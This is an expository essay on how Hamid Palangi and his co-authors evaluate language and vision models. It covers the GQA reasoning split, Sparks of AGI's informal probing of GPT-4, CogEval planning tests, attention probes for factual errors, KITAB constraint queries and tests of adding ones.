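# How Hamid Palangi and his co-authors measure what language models can and cannot do

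## What Palangi has said, and what must be inferred from joint papers

Hamid Palangi is a computer scientist who works on language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce new text, and on models that combine language with images. He is a research scientist at Google and previously worked at Microsoft Research. In 2023 he was one of fourteen authors of *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which described GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, as an early and incomplete form of general intelligence, based largely on informal tests. He has also co-authored papers that take nearly the opposite approach, using controlled tests to find out where a model fails and why. Both kinds of work are model evaluation, which usually relies on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. The result is usually an aggregate score, a single number, most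 often average accuracy, that summarizes a model's results on the whole set.

Palangi earned his doctorate at the University of British Columbia, where he worked mainly on compressive sensing, the recovery of a signal from few measurements. He first encountered deep learning there in 2012, at a talk by Li Deng of Microsoft Research. By 2020 he was a senior researcher at Microsoft, building neuro-symbolic models (neural networks joined to explicit logical or grammatical structure) that answered questions about texts and pictures, captioned images and solved algebra problems. His Google Research profile page, *Hamid Palangi*, lists later work on planning, software agents and forecasting, but gives no date for his move to Google.

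Palangi comes closest to stating a principle in his own voice in a short passage of a September 2020 interview for the IEEE Signal Processing Society's *Series to Highlight Young Professionals in Signal Processing*. Asked how his work affects society, he first mentioned applications such as describing pictures for people with impaired vision. He then said that developers need to understand the mechanisms inside "huge black-box models" so that they can explain how a model reaches each decision and, where possible, go back and fix the model. These are reasons to trace errors to their causes, but he did not describe a method for doing so or mention benchmarks or scores.

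Oddly, the interview ends with a different kind of test. Palangi recalled a 2013 keynote in which Geoffrey Hinton showed a small neural network continuing the words "The meaning of life is" with near gibberish. Palangi then gave a coherent continuation by GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and remarked on the improvement. He compared one output per model on a single prompt and judged them by eye. This was a closing pleasantry, and little can be inferred from it, but it resembles on a small scale the open-ended probing in Sparks, which tested GPT-4 with improvised new tasks and judged the answers case by case.

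A search for other talks and posts found no general statement of method and only one further text under his name, Microsoft Research's *(De)ToxiGen* (2022). Palangi wrote this blog post, about a dataset for hate speech filters, with the engineer Dipankar Ray. They write that the hateful examples in older datasets tended to be either too easy because they were full of slurs or too hard because they were full of in-jokes, while the neutral examples rarely mentioned minority groups. A filter trained on such data may flag every mention of a group and still miss politely worded hatred. The project team therefore had a language model write 274,000 hateful and neutral statements about 13 groups. For some of these, the team used a particular filter during generation to steer the model towards statements that filter would misjudge.

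The steering worked, but it also made the output less likely to match the prompt. HateBERT, one such filter, misclassified 26.4% of the steered statements, against 16.8% of those from ordinary generation. But when the prompt was hateful, only 40.3% of steered outputs were hateful, against 67.7% of ordinary ones. Targeting a system's weak points can thus make a test's answer key less reliable, and human annotators checked only about 4,500 statements per method. Palangi and Ray accept this problem because, they argue, every filter has its own vulnerabilities, which depend on its training data. They make this argument only about filters, not about the evaluation of models in general.

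### Scoring reasoning apart from perception

The actual methods are found in papers with several authors. An early and unusually clear example is *Neuro-Symbolic Visual Reasoning* (2020), from the same year as the interview. In it, Amizadeh, Palangi and colleagues studied models that answer questions about photographs. Palangi is the second of its five authors.

Suppose a model is asked whether there is a husky in the living room. It can answer wrongly because it mistakes a wolf for a husky, or because it identifies every object correctly but combines the facts badly. It can also answer correctly without relying much on the image, by using patterns in language and the world that it learned in training. Accuracy measures only whether the answer is right, so it cannot separate these cases. The authors wanted to know how much of a model's score came from perception and how much from what they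 call reasoning.

They used GQA, a dataset of 22 million questions about 130,000 real photographs. For much of GQA, each picture comes with a scene graph (a list of its objects, their attributes and their relations), and each question comes with a program that lists the steps to the answer. The authors translated these programs into formulas of first-order logic, the standard logic of "there is" and "for all". Their system, ∇-FOL, evaluates the formulas with probabilities instead of true and false.

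A small invented case shows the arithmetic. The question is whether the picture contains a red chair, and the detector has found two objects. A neural network, which the authors call the visual oracle, puts the first object at 0.9 for "chair" and 0.8 for "red", and the second at 0.3 and 0.5. "And" means multiplication, so the objects score 0.72 and 0.15 as red chairs. "There is" means one minus the probability that every object fails:

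1 − (1 − 0.72)(1 − 0.15) ≈ 0.76

If the threshold is one half, the answer is yes. For "all objects are red chairs", the rules multiply 0.72 by 0.15 instead. They assume that the separate judgements are independent, given the picture's features. This logical part does not learn from data. If the formula is right but the answer is wrong, the error must come from the oracle's judgements about the picture.

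The authors first gave the system perfect perception by reading the facts off the scene graphs. It answered 96% of the questions in GQA's validation set correctly, and the authors found annotation errors in almost all of the rest. Next they replaced the scene graphs with features from Faster-RCNN, a standard object detector, and trained an oracle on those features. Accuracy fell to 51.86% on a separate test set. They concluded that GQA scores mainly reflect perception, and that a higher score does not necessarily mean better reasoning.

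Amizadeh and colleagues also used this second run, the base model, to sort the questions. The questions it answered correctly form the easy set, because perception plus plain logic was enough for them, and the rest form the hard set. Any other model that uses the same visual features then gets two scores, its accuracy on the hard set and its error rate on the easy set. They scored MAC, a network that reasons in several steps; LXMERT, a network with heavy pretraining on pictures and text; and their own ∇-FOL, with and without a calibrator, an added part that learns to adjust the oracle's probabilities to the wording of the question.

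| Model | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, hard set | Errors, easy set |
|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 61.07% | 38.43% | 17.87% |
| MAC | 55.37% | 30.54% | 23.70% |
| ∇-FOL | 51.45% | 1.81% | 2.39% |
| ∇-FOL with calibrator | 54.76% | 12.91% | 6.32% |

LXMERT beats MAC on every measure, which the authors attribute to its pretraining, which helps where visual information is incomplete. It is less clear whether hard-set accuracy measures reasoning. The authors say language habits and real-world biases can help a model recover the right answer, so an educated guess counts the same as an inference. Guessing matters most on questions with two possible answers, where random guessing would score about 50% on the hard set. MAC scored 58.77% on those questions and 18.12% on open questions, where guessing helps less.

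### Two models with nearly the same score

MAC and the calibrated ∇-FOL are less than one percentage point apart overall. Someone choosing between them on the aggregate score would call it a tie. Yet MAC gets more than twice as many of the hard questions right, and makes nearly four times as many errors on the easy ones. The overall figure is a weighted average, with about 52% of the questions in the easy set and 48% in the hard set:

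MAC: 0.52 × 76.3 + 0.48 × 30.5 ≈ 54

∇-FOL with calibrator: 0.52 × 93.7 + 0.48 × 12.9 ≈ 55

Both sums come within about a point of the published totals. Strength on one group of questions has offset weakness on the other, and the average hides this. Disaggregation, or reporting results separately for each type of input or test condition, reveals it.

The example is flawed because the easy set consists of exactly the questions that ∇-FOL's base model got right. The low error rate on that set and the poor result on the hard set are therefore partly due to how the questions were sorted. The comparison shows how an average can mislead, but it is not a fair comparison of the two systems. Comparing MAC with LXMERT is fairer, since neither was used to sort the questions.

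The same figures allow a cleaner comparison, between ∇-FOL with and without its calibrator. The calibrator raised overall accuracy by 3.3 points, but it also raised errors on the easy set from 2.39% to 6.32%, so the system failed more often on questions for which the picture held all the information it needed. The authors call this one of the dangers of trading strict logic for a better overall score. The entire gain in overall accuracy came from questions with two possible answers, while accuracy on open questions stayed at 41.22%.

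The drop from 96% to 52% illustrates the control condition, a version of a test that changes one factor so that researchers can trace a difference in results to it. The logic and the correct programs stayed the same while the source of visual facts changed, so the authors could attribute the drop to perception. The two runs also used different sets of questions, but this can hardly explain a gap of 44 points.

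Splitting up a score does not solve the problems of saturation and contamination. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too high for it to distinguish between them. GQA would reach that point somewhere near 96%, because most of what remains is faulty annotation; two models at 95% and 96% might differ only in which mistakes in the answer key they matched. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, is harder to notice. If MAC's training data had included some of the hard questions (nothing suggests that it did), part of its 30.54% would be memory, and the split by difficulty would make that memory look like reasoning. Checking for this would require another control condition, such as fresh questions of the same kind about new pictures.

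### Whose papers they are

Most of the evidence about language models comes from six joint papers, one of which is *Sparks*. *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* covers planning, and *Attention Satisfies* connects factual errors with signals inside the model. *Exploring Group and Symmetry Principles in Large Language Models* deals with arithmetic. *Eureka* compares large models across a set of benchmarks, and *MMMT-IF* tests whether models keep to their instructions through a long conversation with images. The table follows *Hamid Palangi*, his page in the computer science bibliography dblp, and gives the year each paper first appeared.

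| Paper | Year | Palangi's place | Number of authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sparks* | 2023 | 12th | 14 |
| CogEval | 2023 | 6th (7th in the preprint) | 8 |
| *Attention Satisfies* | 2023 | 6th | 8 |
| Group and symmetry | 2024 | 2nd | 2 |
| *Eureka* | 2024 | 5th | 9 |
| *MMMT-IF* | 2024 | 5th | 5 |

Author order is weak evidence of who did what. *Sparks* and *Eureka* list their authors alphabetically. Palangi is listed last on *MMMT-IF*, a place that often, though not always, goes to a senior adviser. He is not the first author of any of the six papers, so the ideas in each belong to its authors jointly, and we can say only that Palangi put his name to them.

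Palangi's colleagues at Microsoft Research wrote the benchmark KITAB, which often appears in lists of his work by mistake. dblp does not list it under his name. The mistake is understandable because he co-authored two related papers. KITAB tests whether a model can find items that meet given constraints, which are checkable conditions such as a publication date within a certain range. It takes this way of framing a factual question from *Attention Satisfies*, and *Eureka* later included KITAB among its benchmarks.

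Besmira Nushi, who wrote five papers with Palangi from 2022 to 2024, described the wider programme in *Evaluation and Understanding of Foundation Models*, a talk at the Microsoft Research Forum in January 2024 (Nushi, 2024). She explained why evaluation is hard. Newly emerged abilities often have no benchmark, and existing benchmarks may be saturated or have leaked into training data. The wording of the prompt or an update to the model can matter as much as the model's quality. Her team responded by building new benchmarks and then looking inside the models for patterns associated with common errors. She gave two examples of this work: KITAB, on which recent models met users' constraints only about half the time, and the finding that factual errors are associated with weak attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words.

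The second half of that response is close to what Palangi asked for in 2020, an understanding of a model's internal mechanisms that helps developers repair it. He also co-wrote two of Nushi's examples, the attention study and ToxiGen. But she was speaking for her team and did not mention him, so the talk is only indirect evidence of his own views, though it is good evidence of what his frequent collaborators thought they were doing.

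Abstracts on his Google Research page show that Palangi and his co-authors continued to distrust single numbers in later work. One introduces TFRBench, a forecasting benchmark that scores a model's stated reasoning as well as its numerical accuracy, because accuracy alone doesn't show how the model reached its forecast. Another concerns calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 70% of days, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which day to take an umbrella. Palangi and his co-authors therefore propose a measure that also rewards informativeness.

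## Open-ended testing of GPT-4 in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (March 2023) runs to about 155 pages. Its central claim is that the version of GPT-4 it tested "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of artificial general intelligence (AGI). It reports that GPT-4 came "strikingly close to human-level performance" on tasks from mathematics, coding, vision, medicine, law, psychology and other fields, and often far surpassed ChatGPT. The authors place GPT-4 in a new group of models, along with ChatGPT and Google's PaLM, that they consider more generally intelligent than earlier AI. Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023) quoted a bolder phrase, "a significant step towards AGI".

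"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" takes its definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement by a group of psychologists, who described a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, comprehending complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience. (The paper cites the statement from a 1997 editorial, as the sceptical podcast episode *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella* (2023) noted.) This definition is a problem for the claim that GPT-4 shows sparks of general intelligence, because the paper itself reports that GPT-4 plans badly. Sébastien Bubeck, the lead author, also said that GPT-4 remembered nothing between sessions and could not easily learn new concepts. For those reasons he accepted an interviewer's description of it as "lowercase" AGI.

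The authors tested an unfinished model. Microsoft saw a demonstration in September 2022 and then gave a limited number of employees access under a non-disclosure agreement, according to This American Life's *Greetings, People Of Earth*, a radio programme that interviewed several of the authors. The model worked only with text. OpenAI had not yet fine-tuned it to avoid hate speech and misinformation, and Microsoft later said the public version was less powerful, according to a New York Times article that Khaleej Times reprinted. The authors did not know what the training data contained. Both accounts quote Bubeck and his co-authors Peter Lee and Ece Kamar, but neither mentions Palangi's part in the work.

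### Why the authors set benchmarks aside

Bubeck explained the method in Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023), a podcast from the month the paper came out. He thought GPT-4 might have been trained on the usual benchmarks. His example was BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks whose designers planted a code in the files. A model that can reproduce the code has probably been trained on some of those files, and GPT-4 could reproduce it. Bubeck concluded that GPT-4 had been trained on all of BIG-bench. The code can't prove that, but it was a good reason to distrust GPT-4's results on those tasks. He also found the existing benchmarks far too easy for GPT-4.

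His other reason was the model's generality. A benchmark with one right answer per question suits a system built for one task, but GPT-4 could write film reviews, hold a conversation and use software tools. A film review that differs from the one in the answer key may be better or worse. Tests designed for people can also miss abilities that people are assumed to have. On a mock interview for programming jobs at Amazon, GPT-4 outscored every human user of the website that offered it. Such interviews don't check whether candidates will remember today's work tomorrow, because people normally do, so they miss GPT-4's inability to do so.

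The authors made up tasks that they believed nobody had put online, asked follow-up questions and judged the answers themselves. In one task, they asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. ChatGPT proposed balancing the nail on the bottle and the eggs on the nail. GPT-4 suggested laying the eggs on the book in a three-by-three square and resting the laptop on top. Both models received the same prompt, which allows a rough comparison, but this was a single puzzle with no scoring rule.

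### The unicorn

In the best-known test, GPT-4 had to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams with typed commands. Bubeck chose this task because he was fairly sure that nobody had posted a unicorn in TikZ, so GPT-4 would have nothing to copy. The picture was crude but recognisable, with an oval body, rectangles for legs and a small yellow triangle for a horn.

The authors gave GPT-4 the same drawing prompt three times over about a month, while OpenAI was still refining the model, and the drawings became more sophisticated. Steady improvement across three drawings is less likely to be a fluke than one good drawing, and because the prompt stayed the same, it suggests that the model improved. But language models give different answers to the same prompt, so three drawings are too few to rule out chance.

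When Bubeck showed her the picture, Kamar objected that the model had surely memorised a pink unicorn from somewhere. The authors therefore deleted the code for the horn, turned the animal to face the other way, and asked a new session of GPT-4, which had no access to the earlier conversation, to add the horn. GPT-4 put it on the head, whereas a horn recited from memory with its old coordinates would have been in the wrong place on the turned animal.

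This comes close to a control condition, and it makes plain copying unlikely. But the unicorn test has only one altered drawing, whereas Amizadeh and colleagues counted errors over thousands of questions when they changed the source of visual facts. Bubeck and colleagues could easily have taken drawings of fifty animals, removed a part from each, turned half of them round and counted how many GPT-4 repaired. Without such a count, Bubeck's conclusion that GPT-4 "really understands what is a unicorn" goes well beyond the evidence.

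### The parts with numbers

Other parts of the paper look much more like ordinary evaluation. For coding, the authors collected 100 problems that LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews, posted after 8 October 2022, when GPT-4's pretraining was over. In *Comparing large language models and human programmers for generating programming code*, Hou and Ji (2024) compare these results with their own results from contests held after September 2021.

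| Difficulty | *Sparks*, one attempt | *Sparks*, five attempts | Hou and Ji, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 68.2% | 86% | 86% |
| Medium | 40.0% | 60% | 58% |
| Hard | 10.7% | 14% | 15% |

Outsiders got nearly the same result with problems they had picked themselves, which is reassuring. The figures in the first column fit a set of 22 easy, 50 medium and 28 hard problems, of which GPT-4 solved 38, so the 10.7% is three of the hard problems.

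The authors judged this to be about human level, but their human baseline is weak. They used LeetCode's acceptance rate, which, as Hou and Ji point out, covers all past submissions, many of which may be copies of published solutions. Hou and Ji's results do support the authors' decision to filter problems by date. Within five attempts, GPT-4 solved every problem from before September 2021, its stated training cut-off, and a much smaller share of later ones. A date filter is still imperfect, since an interview question can circulate for years before LeetCode posts it.

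In mathematics, the authors did use public benchmarks, despite their worries about contamination. GPT-4 scored 87.1% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 42.5% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Minerva, a Google model with extra training on mathematical text, had scored 58.8% and 33.6%. The authors also sorted GPT-4's errors into arithmetic mistakes, misread problems and wrong approaches, a scheme that *ARB* (2023), a later benchmark of advanced reasoning, adopted. This sorting is more useful than the score alone because a calculator can help with arithmetic mistakes but not with a wrong approach.

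### The failures

The most careful measurement in *Sparks* is of a task GPT-4 did badly, calculating A × B + C × D for random whole numbers without writing out the steps. When the numbers were between 0 and 9, GPT-4 got 58% of 100 samples right. Accuracy fell to 16% for numbers from 10 to 19, 12% for numbers from 20 to 39, and zero for numbers from 99 to 199.

They then changed the prompt so that GPT-4 wrote out the intermediate steps. For 116 × 114 + 178 × 157, it would write down 13,224 and 27,946 before adding them to get 41,170. Accuracy rose to 100% for numbers up to 40 and to 90% for numbers up to 200. The ranges do not match exactly, but the model and the kind of sum stayed the same, so the written steps must account for nearly all of the difference.

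Bubeck's favourite failure was a puzzle in which GPT-4 may change one number in a sum to reach a new total. In an invented example, the sum is 3 × 7 + 5 × 4 = 41 and the target is 48. Changing the 3 to a 4 adds the required 7, but finding that change means trying the options before answering. GPT-4 named a change more or less at random, then made further mistakes in justifying its wrong answer.

GPT-4 showed the same weakness in text tasks. The authors asked it for a short poem whose last line reverses the word order of the first and is still grammatical. This requires choosing the first line with the last in mind, and GPT-4's last line was ungrammatical. In a test with invented software tools, it called a function that worked in reverse as if it were the ordinary one. It also placed a McDonald's at gate C2 of the Seattle airport, where there is none.

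"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" attributes GPT-4's failures to the lack of planning in next-word prediction. GPT-4 produces its answer one word at a time, based on the text so far, and cannot go back to revise. If a sum needs intermediate results, the model can build on them only once they are in the text, so writing out the steps helps. Bubeck thought that next-word prediction might be a perfectly good way to train a model, but that a system for generating text would need something more to plan and correct itself.

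The arithmetic results fit this diagnosis, but they also fit a narrower one, that the model can do only a limited amount of calculation per word. *Sparks* did not test a comparable system that generates text in another way, so it cannot show that next-word prediction causes the failures. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) still cites them as evidence in its survey of arguments against next-word prediction, along with the path-finding failures in the planning study CogEval.

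### The critics and the authors' defence

Anyone who reports open-ended tests has to choose which answers to print. To its credit, *Sparks* prints failures as well as successes, but it gives no success rate for the unicorn drawing or the egg-stacking problem, so readers cannot tell how typical those answers are. Outsiders could not repeat the tests because they had no access to the early version of GPT-4. They could test only the public version, which had some of the same failures. *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023) found it unreliable at elementary addition and multiplication.

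Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent critic of language models, called the paper a press release "masquerading as science". OpenAI had not disclosed the training data, so nobody outside the company could check whether GPT-4 was reasoning or recalling. The coding test partly addresses this problem because its dates limit what the model could have seen, but most of the other tests depend on the authors' belief that their questions were new. Marcus also complained that the central claim was open to any interpretation, and asked whether a calculator might also count as an early yet incomplete AGI.

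That complaint is harder to answer, because the paper sets no threshold that GPT-4 could have failed to reach. Fortune (2026) describes a later attempt to supply one by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and colleagues, who divide general intelligence into ten domains and score each model as a percentage. GPT-5, released more than two years after the paper, scored 57%.

Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University, who had worked with Palangi on ToxiGen, told the New York Times in May 2023 that the paper was an example of big companies "co-opting the research paper format into PR pitches". Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. In the article, which Khaleej Times carried, Sap also pointed out that the authors admit in their introduction that their approach is subjective and informal and may not meet rigorous scientific standards. Bubeck and Lee's explanation of the title gives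 some support to Sap's criticism, since they said they chose "Sparks of AGI" because they thought it would capture other researchers' imagination.

Informal probing was defensible because GPT-4 might have seen any published test, and the authors wanted to describe abilities for which no test existed. But Bubeck did not think it was enough in the long run. He compared GPT-4 to a waterfall. Nobody learns about the phases of water by staring at a waterfall, so researchers need small controlled experiments with pure water.

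That view of what open-ended probing can do seems about right. One good drawing shows that GPT-4 can produce it, and one wrong sum can reveal a weakness that nobody had thought to measure. But the claim that GPT-4 is close to human level on all these tasks depends on how often it succeeds, which the authors did not measure for most of them.

### What later models have overcome

Bubeck said that GPT-4 clearly could not discover new mathematics. Later models have done so. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) reports that mathematicians, including Fields medallists, now use AI to solve open problems. Models also improved quickly at coding. In *LeetCodeDataset* (2025), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved 65% of 256 newly released problems on the first attempt. GPT-4 had solved 38%, but on a different set of problems.

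The weakness in arithmetic has been harder to fix. Bie and colleagues asked seven models and model set-ups to add two numbers and write just the answer, with 100 sums for each length from 1 to 100 digits. The accuracy of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell significantly as the numbers grew. Most of their errors came from misaligning the numbers or mishandling a carry. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when it could run code, and then failed only when it did not use the code or miscopied the result. These 2025 models still make arithmetic errors, but most of the sums are much longer than those in *Sparks*, so the weakness now appears on much harder problems.

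The evidence on planning is divided, and it comes from small open models, whose internals researchers can inspect and alter. Rhyme is a convenient test because poets usually have the rhyming word in mind before they reach the end of the line. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), researchers changed the internal signals for a rhyme at the end of a couplet's first line. Models with 8 to 14 billion parameters then ended the second line on the new rhyme. The words before it also changed, but the researchers found no strong sign that the models chose those words to prepare for the rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that information about the coming rhyme is concentrated at the last word of the first line and at the line break.

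The model may not use the information that researchers can read at the line break as a plan. In *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), researchers suppressed the original rhyme at that point in a Gemma model and injected a different word. The injected word appeared at the very start of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme never changed. If the positive results hold up, though, a model trained only to predict the next word can look at least a few words ahead, and *Sparks* was too quick to blame GPT-4's failures on the training method or on writing word by word.

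## Controlled experiments on planning, factual recall and arithmetic

In September 2023, six months after *Sparks*, Palangi co-authored *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* with Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues. They noted a surge of studies claiming that language models had developed human-level cognitive abilities, and objected that most such claims "are based on anecdotes rather than systematic evaluation". Their text never names *Sparks*, though the opening sentence cites it for the observation that models "display apparent competence" on some cognitive tasks. The objection comes two sentences later, without a citation.

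### Planning with a map

A cognitive map is an internal representation of how the parts of an environment connect. The idea comes from the psychologist Edward Tolman, whose rodents explored a maze without reward, then took the shortest route to a reward as soon as there was one. They must have learned the layout while exploring, because they had not been trained to take that route.

CogEval is a protocol for testing cognitive abilities in language models. The researcher first names the ability and picks tasks that psychologists use to measure it. In this study, the human versions of the tasks used videos and sequences of pictures, so they are unlikely to appear as text in the models' training data. Momennejad and colleagues turned six graphs (sets of points joined by connections) into prompts. Some were simple lines and trees, and others were "community" graphs, which have dense clusters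 with few links between them. The points could be rooms, people or objects. They set 15 tasks, such as finding a shortest path or a detour, and ran each prompt at three temperatures, a setting that controls how random the output is. They ran every prompt 30 times for the three OpenAI models but only once for the others. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each factor affected the odds of a correct answer.

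In the simplest prompt, a lobby has two doors, one to room 1 and one to room 2. Room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, which holds $10. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, which holds $50. The best first choice is room 2. The researchers then add that room 3 now leads to room 6, and room 4 to room 5. The best first choice is now room 1, but no sentence in the prompt describes the whole route from the lobby to the $50. The model has to join the old first half to the new second half, so remembering a route is not enough.

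The paper names eight models, though its results table has nine columns. These are the average scores of four of them, where 1 is perfect:

| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 1 | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal one step away | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Two steps | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Three steps | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Any number of steps | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
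| New shortcut | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| New shortcut, with a step-by-step prompt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.17 |

The scores varied a great deal around these averages. The paper reports "standard errors" of about 0.4 for many of GPT-4's scores, but these are presumably standard deviations, since a standard error on this scale cannot exceed about 0.09 with 30 runs. The shape of the graph accounted for more of the variation than the choice of model, and temperature made no significant difference. Graph size alone did not explain the difficulty, since the models did worse on a tree with 7 points than on parallel lines with 12.

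Models failed in three ways on the community graphs. Suppose doors join room A to B, B to C, A to C, and C to D, so the shortest way from A to D is through C. A model might invent a door from A to D, take the longer route A–B–C–D, or loop through A–B–C–A. GPT-4 invented connections in more than 20% of its four-step plans. When the goal was one cluster away, it failed to find the shortest path in all 30 runs at temperature 0 and succeeded in at most 10% of runs at higher temperatures.

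Yet the models did well when Momennejad and colleagues asked them only to list which points were connected. This control condition shows that the models could read the connections but went wrong in using them. The researchers suggest that the models can reuse a route that the prompt spells out but cannot build one from separate connections, possibly because they have no cognitive map. However, the researchers had no human baseline for the text versions, and people might also get lost in a written description of 15 rooms.

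### Attention as a warning sign

CogEval uses a model's answers to infer what happens inside it. In *Attention Satisfies* (2023), Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, including Palangi, examined models' internal signals directly to try to predict factual errors.

Palangi and his co-authors treat a factual question as a set of constraints. For example, a request for a film by a certain director that won a certain award has two constraints. Each constraint consists of the words that state it and a verifier, which returns 1 if the answer meets the constraint and 0 otherwise. An answer is factually correct only if every verifier returns 1. Checking each constraint separately shows which part of an answer is wrong, as when a film has the right director but did not win the award.

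Language models process text in layers, and each layer has several attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the point where the next word will appear. Each head divides a total weight of 1 among the words so far. For a question about when Kobe Bryant was born, Palangi and his co-authors record the weight each head gives to each piece of his name and keep the largest value. They also use the length of a vector to measure how much information the head carries over from the name.

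In questions about basketball players' birth years, strong attention to the name tended to go with correct answers and weak attention with wrong ones. The SAT Probe uses this pattern to make predictions. It is a logistic regression on the attention weights:

P(constraint met) = σ(w · A + b)

A is the list of weights from all heads and layers. The coefficients w and b come from questions whose answers the researchers have checked, and σ converts the total to a probability between 0 and 1. For a question with several constraints, the probe multiplies the probabilities, so 0.9 for the director and 0.6 for the award would give 0.54 for the whole answer.

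Palangi and his co-authors tested the probe on Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using more than 40,000 prompts from ten datasets. They compared it with the model's confidence, which is the probability the model assigns to its answer. The probe was about as good as confidence, though often marginally worse, and combining the two usually worked best. Unlike confidence, which gives one figure for the whole answer, the probe can show which constraint is likely to fail. It also works before the model has finished. For the two smaller models, stopping early saved half the computing time on failed answers in most datasets, without making the predictions worse on average.

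These results are only correlational, because Palangi and his co-authors left it to future work to test whether strengthening attention to a name improves the answer. Attention also correlated with how well known a player was, and fame may explain both strong attention and correct answers, since a model has probably seen more text about famous players. Fame can't be the whole explanation, because the probe predicted errors better than popularity did. Some answers were wrong despite attention to the constraint, so weak attention is at best one cause of error.

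### Forgetting a book and ignoring a condition

*KITAB* (Abdin, Gunasekar et al., 2023), which Palangi's colleagues wrote without him, applies the same idea of constraints to books. It tests whether GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 can list all the books by a given author that meet one or two further constraints, such as a publication date, the first letter of the title or a city name in the title. The dataset has 12,989 queries covering 611 authors.

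Some constraints leave far fewer correct answers than others. The authors measure this with constrainedness, the share of candidate items that a constraint rules out:

constrainedness = 1 − S/N

The constrainedness of a constraint is 1 − S/N, where N is the number of candidates and S is the number that meet the constraint. Toni Morrison wrote eleven novels, three of which appeared between 1970 and 1980. If all eleven are the candidates, the constrainedness of that date range is 1 − 3/11, or about 0.73.

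The experiment has four main conditions. In the first, the model lists all of an author's books, with no further constraint. In the second, it has to apply the constraint as well, using only its parametric knowledge, what it can recall from training. In the third, the prompt supplies the full list of the author's books, and the model only has to filter it. In the fourth, the model writes its own list first and then filters that. GPT-4 had these results on queries with one book constraint:

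| Result | From memory | Own list first | Full list supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed books not by the author | 26% | 33% | 0% |
| Listed books by the author that met the constraint | 51% | 49% | 78% |
| Listed books by the author that broke it | 24% | 19% | 21% |
| Correct books that the model found | 24% | 26% | 70% |
| Queries answered perfectly | 8% | 8% | 31% |

When GPT-4 answered from memory, between 12% and 41% of the books it listed, depending on the type of constraint, were not by the author, and some of those probably do not exist. These errors disappeared once GPT-4 had the full list of the author's books, so they came from missing or faulty knowledge. With the list, GPT-4 still included books that broke the constraint, so those errors must have another cause. A search engine can supply missing titles, but it can't make the model filter them correctly.

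Giving GPT-4 the full list of an author's books reduced constraint violations overall, so Abdin and colleagues' conclusion that the list "is not helpful for satisfying constraints" is too strong. When GPT-4 answered from memory, about 32% of the books it listed that really were by the author broke the constraint (24 out of 75). With the full list, this fell to 21%. The effect depended on the constraint. Violations of date ranges fell from 33% to 10% of listed books, but violations of a rule about the title's last letter rose from 54% to 69%.

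Constrainedness helps to explain that last figure. In a separate control, GPT-4 judged one title at a time and was right about last letters 80% of the time. On average, about 11 titles in 100 met a last-letter constraint. If GPT-4 misjudged a fifth of all titles, it would accept about 9 of the 11 that qualified and 18 of the 89 that did not, so two thirds of its list would be wrong. A moderate error rate on single titles can therefore make most of a list wrong when few titles qualify. But GPT-4 missed more than half of the qualifying titles, rather than a fifth, which suggests that working through a whole list added errors.

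### Adding ones

The simplest of these experiments is in *Exploring Group and Symmetry Principles in Large Language Models* (Imani and Palangi, 2024), which bases its tests on the four rules that define a group in mathematics. A group is a set with an operation that follows these rules, such as the whole numbers (including negative ones) with addition.

| Rule | Meaning for addition | Example of a test |
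|---|---|---|
| Closure | Adding whole numbers gives a whole number | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5 |
| Identity | Adding zero changes nothing | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 5 |
| Inverse | A number plus its negative is zero | 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Associativity | Grouping does not change the sum | (1 + 1 + 1) + (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 8 |

Palangi and his co-authors asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to add between 5 and 150 ones, and ran each test ten times. Both models were accurate up to 35 ones and then got much worse, except at 50 and 100, where they were right again. Plotting the answers by length showed that GPT-4 also tended to answer 50 or 100 when the true total was only close to one of them, so the correct answers at those two lengths don't show that the models had become better at adding.

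This test measures how long a sum the models can add correctly, so "closure" is an odd name for it. A model that answers 50 when the total is 48 has still given a whole number, which satisfies the rule of closure.

The identity test is a better control, since the added zeros leave the answer unchanged. Accuracy fell sharply and reached zero beyond about 15 terms. It fell most when the zeros were scattered at random and least when they came at the end. The greater length of the sums cannot explain the drop, because the models could add as many as 35 ones without zeros. Imani and Palangi compare the zeros to irrelevant details in a word problem, such as a third child's peaches in a question about apples.

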